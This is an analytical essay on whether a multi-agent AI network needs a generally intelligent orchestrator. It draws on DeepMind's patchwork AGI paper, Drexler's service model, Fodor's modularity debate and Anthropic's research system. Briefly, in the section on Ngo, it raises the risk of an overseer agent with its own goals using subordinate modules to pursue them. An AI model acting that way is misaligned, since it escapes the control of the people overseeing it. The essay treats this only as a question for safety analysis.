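# Must the orchestrator of an agent network be generally intelligent?

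## The objection and the proposals it is aimed at

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single AI system that can do any task people routinely do. Some researchers think general capability could instead come from a network of AI agents that are each good at a few things and together cover everything. An agent here is a language model that works in steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter and reading the results. Patchwork AGI is the general capability of a network in which no single agent is general.

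Something in an agent network has to decide what the parts of a job are, which specialist does each part and how the results fit together. If the component that does this for law, chemistry and bookkeeping must itself understand all three fields, then the network already contains a general intelligence that uses the specialists as tools.

The answer affects how one would test for AGI. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out that most safety methods focus on one powerful system, and they want researchers to monitor and regulate networks as well. If the orchestrator has to be as capable as the whole network, a laboratory could find AGI by testing the orchestrator alone, but that test would miss a network that reaches AGI with a much weaker orchestrator.

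### Who does what in a network of agents

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the idea with a financial analysis report. Agent A takes the job and asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specializes in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, works out trends from those figures and the market news. Agent A then summarizes everything. They conclude that the group has a capability that none of its members has.

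Agent A is the orchestrator, the component that plans a task, assigns its parts to others and combines what comes back. B, C and D are workers. A's job has separable functions, and it helps to keep them apart:

- Planning is splitting the task. Here it is the decision that a financial report consists of finding documents, extracting figures and analysing trends, in that order.
- Routing is choosing who does each part, such as sending the filings to C and the figures to D.
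- Integration is combining the results, which A does when it writes the summary.
- Checking is judging whether the results are right.

No agent in the example has the job of checking. If C reads thousands as millions, D will compute trends from the wrong figures, and A may well write them up.

A seems to lack tools rather than the capability for financial analysis. It can already plan the report and write it, which takes some knowledge of finance, but B has the search tool and D has the code interpreter. Tomašev and colleagues allow that the agents in a network may be copies of one base model. If A and D are copies, giving A the interpreter makes D unnecessary, and the group outperforms A only because it has more tools. The example is more persuasive if C or D has a skill that A would still lack with every tool, for instance because its developers trained it only on accounts.

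The paper gives scaffolding, the software around a model that controls what it does and in what order, as another source of difference between agents. Scaffolding carries knowledge of a particular domain and makes the agent follow the reasoning expected there, but often worsens its performance elsewhere. This also raises the question of whether A has advance competence, which is understanding built into a system before it starts, or run-time competence, which is understanding the system exercises while it works. An engineer who writes "fetch the filings, extract the figures, compute the trends" into a program has planned every future report in advance, and the program can follow the steps without understanding finance. Tomašev and colleagues leave open which kind A has. Their example fits equally well with a frontier model (one of the most capable available at the time) improvising the plan,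 or with a short fixed script and a competent writer at the end of it.

### How a patchwork might coordinate itself

Producing one financial report falls far short of general capability. Tomašev and colleagues describe several routes to the larger network, and the objection applies differently to each.

Agents could delegate jobs directly to whichever agent has the most skill or the right tools. When no agent is good enough, they could split the task further, restate it or work on it jointly. Every agent would then orchestrate some of the time. Each would need information about its own limits and some about its neighbours, but far less than complete knowledge. However, splitting a task further also requires planning, and in this proposal that need arises exactly when no agent in the network has mastered the task.

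A network could also become general suddenly. The proposed trigger is a smarter orchestration framework that is better than its predecessor at distributing tasks and picking the right tools and scaffolds. People or an automated process might install it. If the network became general when only its orchestrator changed, that would show that the network needed the new orchestrator. But the network may need its workers just as much, since the same orchestrator might achieve very little without them. The jump therefore wouldn't show that the orchestrator alone is the AGI.

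Finally, they think it "not inconceivable" that patchwork AGI could emerge "even without a central orchestrator". Agents would borrow each other's skills by exchanging messages, or buy them in agent markets, where prices would partly determine which agent does what. A group that coordinates this way, or by votes or rules, is a leaderless team. Its members must be able to find one another, so the proposal assumes searchable repositories of agents and tools. It also assumes shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's open standard for connecting AI systems to data sources, and the Agent2Agent protocol. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the spread of these standards may matter as much as progress in the agents' own skills. A repository solves part of the routing problem, because an agent can look up who claims to do what. Checking and planning are still needed to establish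 whether the claim is true and whether the task requires that skill.

The patchwork AGI proposal describes two roles for people that are hard to reconcile. In one passage, the main human role in a mature economy of agents is orchestration and verification. Another passage describes a collective that hires people for narrow jobs, which qualifies as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, provided that the collective sets the objectives and does the coordinating itself. If people plan and check the work, they supply the understanding of every domain, and the generality is partly theirs. The second passage is stricter and is the better standard for the hypothesis.

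The paper gives a criterion for recognising a patchwork AGI: the network routinely solves tasks that no constituent agent can solve alone, across enough cognitive domains to meet a threshold for general intelligence. An orchestrator is a constituent agent, so if Agent A could do alone whatever the network does, there is no patchwork AGI. To that extent, the terms of the objection are already built into the criterion. But the criterion does not require every agent to be narrow. The paper's phrase is "sub-AGI agents", and a model can fall short of AGI and still be a generalist, meaning that it is competent across many unrelated domains, whatever its level in each. A network under a mediocre generalist could easily meet the criterion, provided the workers enable it to do much more than the generalist can do alone. "None of them is general" can therefore mean either that none is an AGI or that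 none is a generalist, and the DeepMind hypothesis requires only that none is an AGI.

### Comprehensive AI Services

Tomašev and colleagues name Comprehensive AI Services, a model of advanced AI, as a precedent. Drexler (2019) set it out in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Drexler expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded job, until the collection could do anything one might want from an AGI. One of these services would be to develop new services.

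Drexler places the generality in the development of new services. On his definition, general intelligence requires an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. Each capability is a potential service, so a collection that can produce a new service for any new task has general intelligence, even if none of its members does. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides for a January 2019 workshop, Drexler (2019) wrote, "Automated service development is general intelligence". The longer report describes this capacity as "a pool of functionality" rather than a thing or an agent. The collection need not already contain a component for every domain, but it must be able to make any that is missing.

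Drexler treats coordination as one more service. He points to ordinary software, where complex services already combine narrower ones and some components exist only to coordinate the rest. He also argues that a coordinator could have fairly modest capabilities.

One of them concerns what managers know. Developing and running a chemical-processing plant draws on organic chemistry, mechanical engineering, finance and customer relations. Drexler writes that the task of managing across those fields has "only limited overlap" with the knowledge that is central to each. This is plausible for human managers, but it is weaker as an argument about machines, because humans are generalists to begin with. Limited overlap with every field is also still breadth, since the manager knows at least some chemistry and some finance.

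His other reason is a mechanism for routing. Neural networks commonly represent things as vectors, long lists of numbers arranged so that similar things get similar lists. Drexler proposes to train representations of tasks and of services together, so that a task lands close to the services that are good at it. The vector for a task would reflect the kind of work (vision, planning, language), the subject matter, the form of output and constraints such as speed. A standard measure of closeness between a task vector t and a service vector s is their cosine similarity,

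similarity(t, s) = (t · s) / (|t| |s|).

In a space with many dimensions, two vectors that point in random directions almost always score near zero, so a score well above zero indicates a real match. The system computes the vector for an incoming task, finds the nearest services and calls one. The search takes little compute. Drexler cites an algorithm that returns 100 near neighbours from more than ten million vectors within milliseconds on one processor. Alibaba uses it to recommend products at a scale of billions of items and customers. Developers can also do the matching once, when they build a system, and hard-code the chosen service.

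A product recommender is not a generalist, so routing at least seems possible without much run-time understanding. (The understanding that went into training the vectors counts as advance competence.) But routing alone can't handle a request to design a chemical plant, which has no nearest service until something has broken it into pieces. Drexler answers that a task that falls between existing services goes to slower and more expensive ones. A system that has learned how to learn might train a new model to fill the gap. The next fallback is a set of services that carry out AI research and development, which would also delegate to narrower services. Planning is thus spread through a hierarchy, with no planner that knows everything. This account is coherent, but it does not show that the hierarchy ends in narrow parts, or that no level depends on a component with a broad view of what the new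 task is for.

Drexler could also accept a broad coordinator. He allows individual services to have very wide knowledge. A translation system, for example, might improve by learning psychology, history and chemistry, and still only translate. He was arguing against the assumption that well-integrated general intelligence must take the form of a unitary agent. Proof that coordination requires a generalist would refute the claim that the parts can all be narrow, but it would not refute Drexler's main claim unless the generalist also turned out to be an agent with open-ended goals.

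### An early form of the objection

That last possibility worried Ngo (2019), who wrote the blog post *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* after several months of conversations with Drexler. He argues that even if we had plenty of bounded, effective modules, combining them to do well on new tasks still looks difficult and "will require a broad understanding of the world". He imagines an overseer, a service trained to combine the others for arbitrary tasks. It would need superhuman planning ability and world knowledge, and would probably have to run for very long periods to carry out and monitor complex plans.

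Ngo's concern is safety, because an overseer with its own goals could use the modules to pursue them. He does not say that the overseer would match the modules at their own work, or that they would add nothing to what it can do. His worry makes more sense if the modules add a good deal, since part of the danger is what the overseer can get them to do.

He also guesses that Drexler would reply that the overseer would itself consist of bounded services. In that case, Ngo says, they would really disagree about how competitive such a decomposition would be, and he has reasons to doubt that it would be. Many complex tasks do not split cleanly. While writing his post, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. He cannot see how one service would hold that impression while another wrote the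 post. He does not object to modularity itself, but he expects designs to lose out if people specify, or can even understand, the modules' roles and interfaces, because training whole systems end to end was already beating such designs on simpler tasks. He adds that humans reuse most of the same faculties from task to task, and that if many services need similar faculties, merging the services would be more efficient.

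Large language models have since borne out part of this. A single model can now write an essay about a high-level idea, without an essay service having to consult an ideas service. But these arguments are about efficiency, and an inefficient network is still possible. Tomašev and colleagues argue, on the other side, that a frontier model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses choose something cheaper that is good enough, which creates demand for specialists. Both may be right. A network could use a broad model where breadth is worth the price and cheap specialists for everything else, which is close to what the objection predicts.

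### The objection step by step

Stated in full, and more strongly than Ngo put it, the objection goes like this:

1. A network has general capability only if something plans, routes and integrates its work in every domain.
2. Planning, routing and integrating the work in a domain take an understanding of that domain.
3. One component must have that understanding for all the domains.
4. So the network's generality is really the generality of that component.

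Ngo's remark about a broad understanding of the world supports premise 2, and his single overseer fits premise 3. The conclusion in line 4 goes beyond anything in his post.

Premise 1 is the hardest to deny outright, but one can still deny that the planning has to happen afresh in every domain. Some tasks can go whole to a single worker and need only routing. Others may be solvable by one procedure that works the same way for any subject. It would break the task into the smallest possible steps, have several agents attempt each step, and take the majority answer. If such a procedure worked everywhere, the network would have coordination in every domain without a coordinator that could tell the domains apart. Similarly, the plan in a market might exist only as the sum of many small decisions to buy and sell.

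The dispute over premise 2 is about how much understanding coordination takes. Drexler's limited overlap is one reason to think it takes little, and his matching of vectors is another, at least for routing. The worker can also supply some of the understanding. A chemist who receives a badly framed request can send back a better one, and so could an agent. The premise leaves out checking, which needs separate treatment. In programming, an orchestrator can use a test suite to reject bad code without understanding it. There is no equivalent for a legal opinion, and judging one may take a reader nearly as good as the writer. Premise 2 is probably true of some domains and false of others, but the argument needs it to be true of all of them. Advance competence offers another reply to the argument, since somebody must understand the domain, but that could be the engineer who wrote the scaffold beforehand.

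Premise 3 hides a slip that is easy to make. Write U(c, d) for "component c understands domain d well enough to coordinate work in it". Premises 1 and 2 give at most

for every d there is some c such that U(c, d),

whereas premise 3 says

there is some c such that for every d, U(c, d).

This inference is invalid, just as the fact that everyone has a mother does not imply that one woman is everyone's mother. A network might have a finance orchestrator, a chemistry orchestrator and so on, with a simple router in front of them.

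The best defence of premise 3 appeals to tasks that cross domains. Planning a chemical plant, for example, takes someone who understands how the choice of process affects the loan. Twenty domains form 190 pairs, and more than a million combinations of two or more, so nobody can build a dedicated orchestrator for each. Either one component spans the domains, or specialist orchestrators have to negotiate about matters that none of them fully understands. Human specialists do this every day, but they share a lot of general knowledge, and the dispute is about whether orchestrators need such knowledge too.

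Someone can grant all the premises without accepting line 4, because understanding a domain well enough to coordinate work in it is different from being able to do the work. An orchestrator could have that understanding in every domain without being able to do the work in any of them. It would be a generalist, but it would not itself have the network's capabilities.

### Three claims that people run together

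Much of the confusion goes away once breadth and strength come apart. Breadth is how many domains a component can handle, and strength is how hard a problem it can solve in each. "The orchestrator must be generally intelligent" can then mean any of these:

- The orchestrator must be broad. It needs some competence in every domain the network covers, possibly at a low level.
- The orchestrator must be as strong as the whole. It needs to be able to solve, in every domain, problems as hard as those the network solves.
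- The network adds nothing to the orchestrator. With the workers' tools and the same amount of computation, it would do as well alone.

If an orchestrator must always be as strong as the whole network, then any general network needs a broad orchestrator, and no network adds capability to its orchestrator, though it may still add speed or save money. Neither consequence implies that the orchestrator must be as strong as the whole. For example, a frontier model in charge of several copies of itself might do just as well alone, given enough time, so the network would add no capability. Yet a much weaker model might run the same copies to the same result, in which case the orchestrator did not have to be strong.

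Testing an orchestrator alone, domain by domain, can show that it is a generalist but not that it had to be. To find out whether breadth is necessary, one has to give a narrow orchestrator capable workers in every domain and see what happens outside its own field. Narrow language models are rare, since even small ones are trained on a little text about everything. Small trained orchestrators are therefore poor evidence on whether breadth is necessary, though they are good evidence on how strong an orchestrator must be. Fixed rules and simple routers make a sharper test because they have no knowledge of any domain.

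The most direct test of whether the orchestrator must be as strong as the whole network is to replace it with a weaker model, keep the same workers and measure performance again. Suppose the network solves 80 of 100 tasks with a strong orchestrator and 75 with a weak one, which solves 30 alone. Then the orchestrator clearly does not have to be as strong as the network. If the score instead fell to around 30, the claim that it does would be much more plausible. Replacing the workers while keeping the orchestrator shows how much the workers contributed to the result.

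Running the orchestrator alone tests whether the network adds anything, provided the comparison is fair. The orchestrator needs the workers' tools, for the same reason that Agent A needs D's interpreter. It also needs the network's computation budget, because several agents usually use more computation than one, and a single model often improves when given more. The best single worker should be tested the same way. If a trivial router sent every task to a frontier model, the network would look general and its orchestrator weak, but the generality would be in one worker. The objection is about a generally intelligent orchestrator, but a generally intelligent worker would equally mean that the network is not patchwork AGI.

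All of these tests can mislead if someone did the planning beforehand. People may have written the decomposition into the scaffold, or a small orchestrator may have trained on plans from a stronger model. The small model's unaided score then understates how much understanding went into the network. Drexler would not object to this, since he treats learning and competence as separable and thinks a fixed system can use what an earlier, larger process learned. But stored plans cover only what somebody foresaw. Ngo's claim was about new tasks, so the most informative test of an orchestrator uses a domain, tools and a problem for which nobody has supplied the decomposition.

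## Fodor's question: what assigns problems to the parts of a mind

Philosophers and psychologists had a similar dispute about the human mind. Some hold that the mind consists entirely of modules, specialised parts that each evolved to handle one kind of problem. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), the philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that something in such a mind would first have to assign each problem to a module, and that it could not be as specialised as the modules. This is the routing part of the objection to patchwork AGI, with modules in place of workers. Fodor's separate argument about integration is harder to answer.

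### What the modules are supposed to be

Fodor did a lot to make the idea of modules respectable. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) he argued that perception and language depend on them. He came to treat encapsulation as their most essential feature. An encapsulated module can use only its input and the information stored inside it. The usual example is a visual illusion such as the Müller-Lyer, in which the arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even after you have measured them. Your visual system can't use your knowledge that the lines are equal.

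Fodor thought that reasoning and planning do not work like this. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby extended the idea to both anyway, in the massive modularity hypothesis. Collins (2001), in *Fodor Encapsulated*, describes their governing metaphor as a Swiss army knife, with separate devices for tasks such as language, recognising faces and detecting cheaters. One reason to believe the hypothesis is that any set of facts permits endless inferences. Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in Cognition*, argue that a mechanism with a narrow function can avoid searching through most of them because natural selection has built in information about its problem.

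Few people defend the hypothesis without exceptions. Sperber's *In defense of massive modularity* (2001) calls its own version "extremist", while Clarke's *The Mind Almost Works That Way* points out that Cosmides and Tooby leave room for some general-purpose components. These exceptions matter because Fodor's argument is a problem only for the claim that every part is specialised. It doesn't rule out a mind with a thousand modules and one general sorter.

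### The input problem

Fodor calls his argument the input problem, and Clarke sets it out from the book. Imagine a mind with two modules. M1 thinks about triangles and M2 thinks about squares. Both are computational devices, so they respond to the form of a representation and not to its meaning. M1 therefore switches on only when a representation has some formal mark, P1, and M2 only when it has another mark, P2. Something must attach the marks before either module can start, and Fodor sees two ways to do it:

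1. A single device examines every representation, and marks some P1 and others P2. It deals with triangles and squares alike, so it is less specialised than M1 or M2, and the mind is not specialised throughout.
2. One device attaches P1 and a different device attaches P2. Each of them receives only some of the representations, so something must already have divided the representations between them. If a single device did that, we are back at the first option. If two devices did it, something must have divided the representations between those two, and so on without end.

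Fodor accepts that the senses might do the initial sorting of problems for perception, where a few detectors for corners and edges can tell a triangle from a square. But he argues that most of the categories people think with do not correspond to anything the senses can detect.

His main example is the module for detecting cheaters, a specialised mechanism for spotting people who take a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. Cosmides proposed it to explain results from the Wason selection task, in which people see some cards and a rule of the form "if p then q", and choose which cards to turn over to check whether anyone has broken it. They tend to reason better when breaking the rule would amount to cheating someone. Their choices also depend on whose side they take. Given the rule that anyone who has worked for 15 years receives a pension, people who imagine being a worker look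 for employers who withhold pensions, while those who imagine being the employer look for workers who get a pension they have not earned.

This mechanism can work only after something has recognised the situation as a social exchange. Suppose a man hands a woman an envelope. He might be paying rent, giving her a birthday card, bribing her or returning something she dropped, and all of these could look exactly alike. To tell them apart, you would need to know who the two people are, what they have agreed and perhaps the local customs. Whatever tells them apart has to consider situations of every kind, so it is less specialised than the cheater module. If it is a module too, something must have activated it, and the regress returns. Fodor adds that an encapsulated device would be very unlikely to infer an exchange reliably from such subtle cues.

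Clarke objects that this picture makes the mind do too much work. In his example, Veronica is dealing with a dishonest used car salesman, and Clarke doubts that she has to work out that cheating is possible there. A mind that did this for every detail of daily life would soon stop functioning. Fodor replied by email that the thinking need not be explicit. That seems fair, since someone can recognize a situation quickly and effortlessly while still relying on a great deal of knowledge.

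In *On the input problem for massive modularity*, Collins usefully separates Fodor's logical argument from his doubt about cues. He argues that the logical argument fails but that the empirical problem is real, and "a problem for everyone". He seems right about the second point, because a general-purpose reasoner must also recognise a bribe from subtle cues, and calling it general-purpose doesn't explain how.

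Even if the logical argument shows that a mind must have a sorter that accepts every representation, that sorter need not be generally intelligent. The sorter in Fodor's example only attaches one of two marks to each representation. Similarly, a post office machine can sort letters about every subject by reading only the postcode. Barrett and Kurzban distinguish how much information a mechanism has access to from how narrowly it processes that information. Their example, taken from the psychologist Steven Pinker, is an internet search engine, which has access to the whole internet but does one specialised thing with it. How much the sorter has to understand depends on whether the feature it looks for can be read directly, like a postcode, or has to be inferred from the situation, like a bribe.

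### Modules that select their own inputs

In *Enzymatic computation and cognitive modularity* (2005), the anthropologist Clark Barrett argues that a mind doesn't need a sorter. Fodor assumes that information reaches a module through a fixed channel, so something must select what goes in. Barrett replaces the channels with a common pool. An enzyme in a cell floats among many kinds of molecules and acts only on those that fit its binding site, so nothing has to deliver the right ones to it. In the same way, every module could have access to the same pool of representations, process only those that match its template, and return its results to the pool for other modules to use. Eyes and ears work without a sorter, since both are exposed to light and sound but each responds to only one of them.

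In the case of the envelope, one module might recognise the man's face. Another might retrieve the information that he owes the woman 500 dollars. A third, which responds whenever money passes from a debtor to a creditor, would mark the event as a repayment, and the cheater module would respond to that mark and check the amount. No component examines everything or decides where anything should go. Fodor's endless regress becomes a finite chain of narrow steps that starts with the senses. Such a chain may not exist for every category people use, but the model shows that Fodor's two options are not the only ones.

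The reply also depends on a broad definition of "specialised". Barrett and Kurzban say that even modus ponens, the rule that takes you from "if p then q" and "p" to "q", has a restricted domain, because it operates only on if–then statements. But these can be about anything. By the same standard, a system that could reason about any English sentence would be specialised in English sentences. This definition may suit psychology, where they think it is more useful to ask what a mechanism computes than whether to call it a "module". It's less helpful for deciding whether narrow parts are enough, since a component can be narrow in the format it accepts and still cover a very wide range of subjects.

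A lock-and-key system will also accept any input that fits. Barrett and Kurzban discuss an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues in which people were reluctant to eat fudge shaped like faeces, even though they knew it was fudge. On the modular interpretation, the shape was enough to trigger disgust, and knowing that the food was fudge had no effect. Selecting inputs by their form therefore routes them without checking that they are what they appear to be.

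### Competition between modules

Critics of that interpretation pointed out that people would eat the fudge for a fairly small payment. Barrett and Kurzban answer that nobody would need paying if knowing it was fudge had switched off the disgust. That is a good answer, but it still requires something in the mind to weigh the money against the disgust, and template matching does not explain how this happens. The same situation may match the templates of several modules whose outputs lead to different actions.

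Tags are one way Barrett's model could handle this. Enzymes can attach molecular tags that regulate other enzymes or change how they act on a molecule, and modules might do something similar. For instance, a module that recognises relatives could tag a debt so that the cheater module ignores it. But the tag helps only if evolution or learning has already given family priority over money in such cases.

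A much older design deals with competition directly. In 1959 the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge described Pandemonium, a scheme for recognising patterns such as letters or hand-keyed Morse code. It consists of many small processes, which he called demons. Some of them measure simple features of the input, such as a horizontal bar or a slanted stroke. Above them is one demon for each possible answer, and all of these receive the same features. If the features have the values f₁, f₂ and so on, the demon for a given letter computes

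score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ,

where the weights w express how strongly each feature counts for or against that letter. In Selfridge's image, the demons shout, and a higher score is a louder shout. A decision demon at the top picks the loudest. If the demon for A scores 9 and the demon for H scores 6, the answer is A. The decision demon can do this without any information about letters, because it only compares numbers. Pandemonium is therefore an early example of routing and arbitration that take almost no run-time understanding.

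For this to work, a 9 from one demon has to mean the same as a 9 from another. If one demon had inflated weights, it would win every time. Selfridge adjusted the weights during training according to how well the whole system performed, so someone had to tell the system whether its answers were right. Natural selection might have done the same for conflicts that our ancestors faced repeatedly, but it can't have done so for new ones.

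Picking the loudest also fails when the best response combines several answers. Suppose your brother hasn't repaid a loan. The cheater module's answer is to break off contact, and the kinship module's is to forget about the loan. You might do better to keep inviting him to dinner but stop lending him money, which is neither module's answer.

### Dennett's stupid homunculi

Perhaps the mind has a part that can work out such compromises. The traditional worry is that this part would be a homunculus, a little person in the head who has all the intelligence that the theory was supposed to explain. In *Brainstorms* (1978), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that homunculi are harmless as long as each is less capable than the whole. A theory can replace a clever homunculus with a team of stupider ones, and each of those with a still stupider team, until the components only answer yes or no and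 a simple machine could replace them. Pandemonium divides the task of reading a letter in this way, among feature detectors, adders and a component that finds the largest number.

Dennett's point greatly weakens Fodor's regress argument, because the regress stops if each round of sorting is simpler than the one before. Even if a mind needs something that can recognise exchanges among situations of all kinds, it can be built from parts that lack this ability.

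But this doesn't show that a mind can do without a general component. A general component can be made entirely of stupid parts, just as a brain is general although none of its neurons is. So a mind could be made of narrow parts at the bottom and still have a general reasoner in charge at a higher level. Whether "none of the parts is general" is true depends on the level at which one counts the parts. For patchwork AGI the relevant parts are whole agents, so a general orchestrator would count against it however simple the orchestrator's own components were. Moreover, Dennett describes a strategy for explaining an ability, and that strategy can fail if nobody finds a suitable team. Fodor thought it would fail for belief formation.

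### Why forming beliefs is harder than routing

Fodor likened ordinary belief formation to the way scientists test theories, and pointed to two features they share. The first, which he called isotropy, is that anything you know might turn out to be relevant to anything else. In principle, he wrote, "our botany constrains our astronomy". The second, which he named after the philosopher W. V. Quine, is that how well supported a belief is depends on your beliefs as a whole. Fodor concluded that an encapsulated module could not form beliefs this way, because it has access to few of your other beliefs.

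In the car lot example, Veronica is looking at a clean two-year-old car at a surprisingly low price. She notices a sticker from a garage in a town upriver, remembers that the town flooded last spring, and begins to suspect that the car has been under water. She had not stored the flood in memory as a fact about cars. Next time the important fact might be about the salesman's divorce, and nobody could list all such facts in advance. She must also decide between the flood and other explanations, such as that the salesman needs money quickly. Which explanation is simpler and more plausible depends on how each fits with everything else she believes.

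Removing the router does not solve any of this, because none of it is a routing problem. Barrett's pool makes Veronica's memory of the flood available to every module, but some module still has to respond to the combination of flood, sticker and price. No single item in the pool is marked with the simplicity of an explanation, so a template has nothing to match. *Why the Enzyme Model of Modularity Fails to Explain Higher Cognitive Processes* (2014) makes a related objection. It accepts that the model lets modules communicate, but argues that global reasoning must also be sensitive to what representations mean, not just their form. That condition may be too strong. Barrett and Kurzban had already argued that all human computational systems process information by its formal properties. If so, the condition would rule out every computational theory of reasoning, modular or not. The difficulty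 about simplicity doesn't depend on that condition, because even a purely formal measure of simplicity would have to take in a large part of what Veronica believes.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who defends massive modularity, responds by weakening the idea of a module. In *Massively Modular Models of Mind*, he says that modules need not be encapsulated in Fodor's sense. A module may draw on some of the information outside it, but not all. He argues that a mental process can't consult everything because it has to finish in a reasonable time. *Modularity of Mind* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replies that a system may have access to an entire database and still look up only a little of it. That seems right, but it leaves Carruthers and his opponents with the same unsolved problem of how the system finds the relevant information. The weaker thesis may also claim too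 little, as Wilson (2008) implies by titling a commentary on Carruthers's book *The Drink You Have When You're Not Having a Drink*.

Carruthers suggests, more specifically, that language combines ideas from several domains when we plan and reason. Modules for different subjects would express their results in sentences, and grammar allows a single sentence to contain material from any of them. This would explain how Veronica can think about floods and wiring together, but not why she believes that the flood damaged the wiring, since grammar would equally allow her to think that the flood improved it. Integration also requires some judgement about which combinations are true, and the language system supplies only a common format. The language system is also hardly narrow in subject matter, since it can express thoughts about every subject. Carruthers may not mind, because in *Moderately Massive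 Modularity* he describes the mind as "massively, but by no means wholly, modular".

Evidence from psychology doesn't support the purer version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who do well at one kind of high-level thinking tend to do well at others, as one would expect if a general mechanism contributed to all of them. Modules that share components could produce the same pattern. But if there were a separate module for detecting cheaters, difficulties in reasoning about social exchanges should sometimes occur alone, and they appear to come with other social impairments.

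In *So How Does the Mind Work?*, Pinker criticizes Fodor's comparison of the mind with science, arguing that it confuses common sense with what the scientific community has achieved over millennia. Most people never connect botany with astronomy, and Veronica might easily have bought the car. A theory of the mind therefore has a lower standard to meet, though even everyday reasoning is global enough to be a problem for encapsulated modules. The comparison can also be used against Fodor, because science integrates knowledge from more fields than any one scientist understands, without an overseer who understands them all. The scientists, however, are all generalists, like Drexler's human managers.

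## Anthropic's research system: a frontier model in charge

An engineer who builds a network of agents can avoid Fodor's problem about integration by putting a generalist in charge. Anthropic did this for a research feature, which it described in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). The orchestrator, called the "lead agent", is a strong model from Anthropic's Claude series, and it creates workers to search the web and the user's own documents. This is the design we would expect if the objection is right, so it's a good case for examining what an orchestrator has to know.

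### One query, step by step

One of Anthropic's tests was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. A single agent worked slowly, one search at a time, and failed. The network split the task among workers and found the answers.

The orchestrator starts by writing out its thinking about how complex the question is, which tools suit it, how many workers to create and what each should do. It saves this plan to an external memory because the system cuts off its context (the text it can take into account) beyond 200,000 tokens, or short pieces of text, and the plan could otherwise be lost. Planning the board question takes little knowledge, because anyone who knows that companies have boards can split it by company. Other questions are much harder to split. For example, some users have asked for help with complicated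 healthcare options, and to plan that research the orchestrator would need some idea of which medical and financial details matter.

Next, the orchestrator writes a brief for each worker, with an objective, an answer format, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of the task. Early versions wrote only short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker then looked into the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. To divide that subject properly, the orchestrator has to know or find out that there was more than one shortage, which takes only about as much knowledge of the subject as a regular newspaper reader has.

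Routing requires even less of the orchestrator, because it creates workers to fit its plan instead of finding the right specialist among existing ones. In the version that Anthropic evaluated, every worker ran on the same model. The orchestrator still has to point workers to the right tools, since a worker searching the web will never find information that exists only in a company's Slack messages.

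The workers search in parallel, usually three to five at a time. Each one judges its results, looks for gaps and chooses its next search, so the workers do some planning and checking too. The orchestrator waits for the whole batch to finish, so it can't correct workers midway and can only fix an incomplete brief in the next round.

When the reports come back, the orchestrator decides whether to continue. For the board question, it can compare the reports with the list of companies to see which are missing. For an open-ended question, it has to judge what a complete answer would contain, which is probably the hardest thing it does. Some early agents carried on when they already had enough information, and others searched endlessly for sources that did not exist.

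The orchestrator then writes the answer from the workers' summaries. It can notice when two workers contradict each other, but it has little information to help it detect that a worker has plausibly misread a page. For code and long reports, Anthropic suggests that workers save their output to files and pass the orchestrator only a reference, because information gets lost when everything goes through the orchestrator. This also reduces how much the orchestrator has to integrate.

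Finally, a citation agent finds the passages in the sources that support the report's claims. This takes careful reading but little knowledge of the subject, and it doesn't establish that a source is right. People supplied some of the judgement about sources. Human testers noticed that early agents favoured content farms, which write pages to rank well in search engines, over academic papers and personal blogs, and the engineers then added advice about source quality to the prompts.

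The prompts also contain much other competence supplied in advance. Anthropic's engineers studied how skilled people do research and wrote down their strategies, including how to break a difficult question into smaller ones. After early versions created 50 workers for simple queries, the engineers added rules about effort: one agent for a simple fact, two to four workers for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. The orchestrator uses this general advice to plan how to divide each question at run time. Anthropic argues that nobody can write such a plan in advance for open-ended research, because each step depends on what the earlier ones find.

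### What the evaluation measured

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 alone against a team in which Opus 4 was the orchestrator and the workers were Claude Sonnet 4, a cheaper and weaker model. On an internal set of research tasks, the team outperformed the single agent by 90.2%. This appears to be a relative gain, such as a rise from 40 to 76, but Anthropic does not give the scores or the number of tasks. For research outputs generally, it has a language model grade each answer on factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and efficient use of tools. The team did especially well on questions that split into many independent searches, such as the board question.

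A team of mostly weaker models therefore nearly doubled the score of the stronger model. The obvious explanation is that the team did more work. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. If those averages hold for this evaluation, the team used nearly four times as many tokens as Opus 4 alone.

Anthropic agrees that multi-agent systems "work mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". Its evidence comes from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. There, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. The share of variance explained is

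R² = 1 − (squared errors of the prediction) / (squared errors of always guessing the average),

so predicting performance from token use removes 80% of the squared error. This doesn't mean that the choice of model hardly matters. If the runs differed greatly in token use and only slightly in the models they used, tokens would explain most of the variance even if a much better model would help a lot. Anthropic also reports that upgrading from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling the token budget of Sonnet 3.7.

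None of these figures isolates the orchestrator's contribution, because Opus 4 led the only team in the comparison. Sonnet 4 might have led the same workers just as well, or much worse. Other researchers have since tried changing the orchestrator while keeping the workers the same.

The evaluation also doesn't show whether the network adds capability to its orchestrator, because Opus 4 alone did not have the team's token budget. It couldn't have used that many tokens in one run, since its context would have filled up. A fairer control would let Opus 4 do the parts of the task one after another, saving notes and starting each part with a fresh context. If it then matched the team, the workers would have saved time and money without adding any capability.

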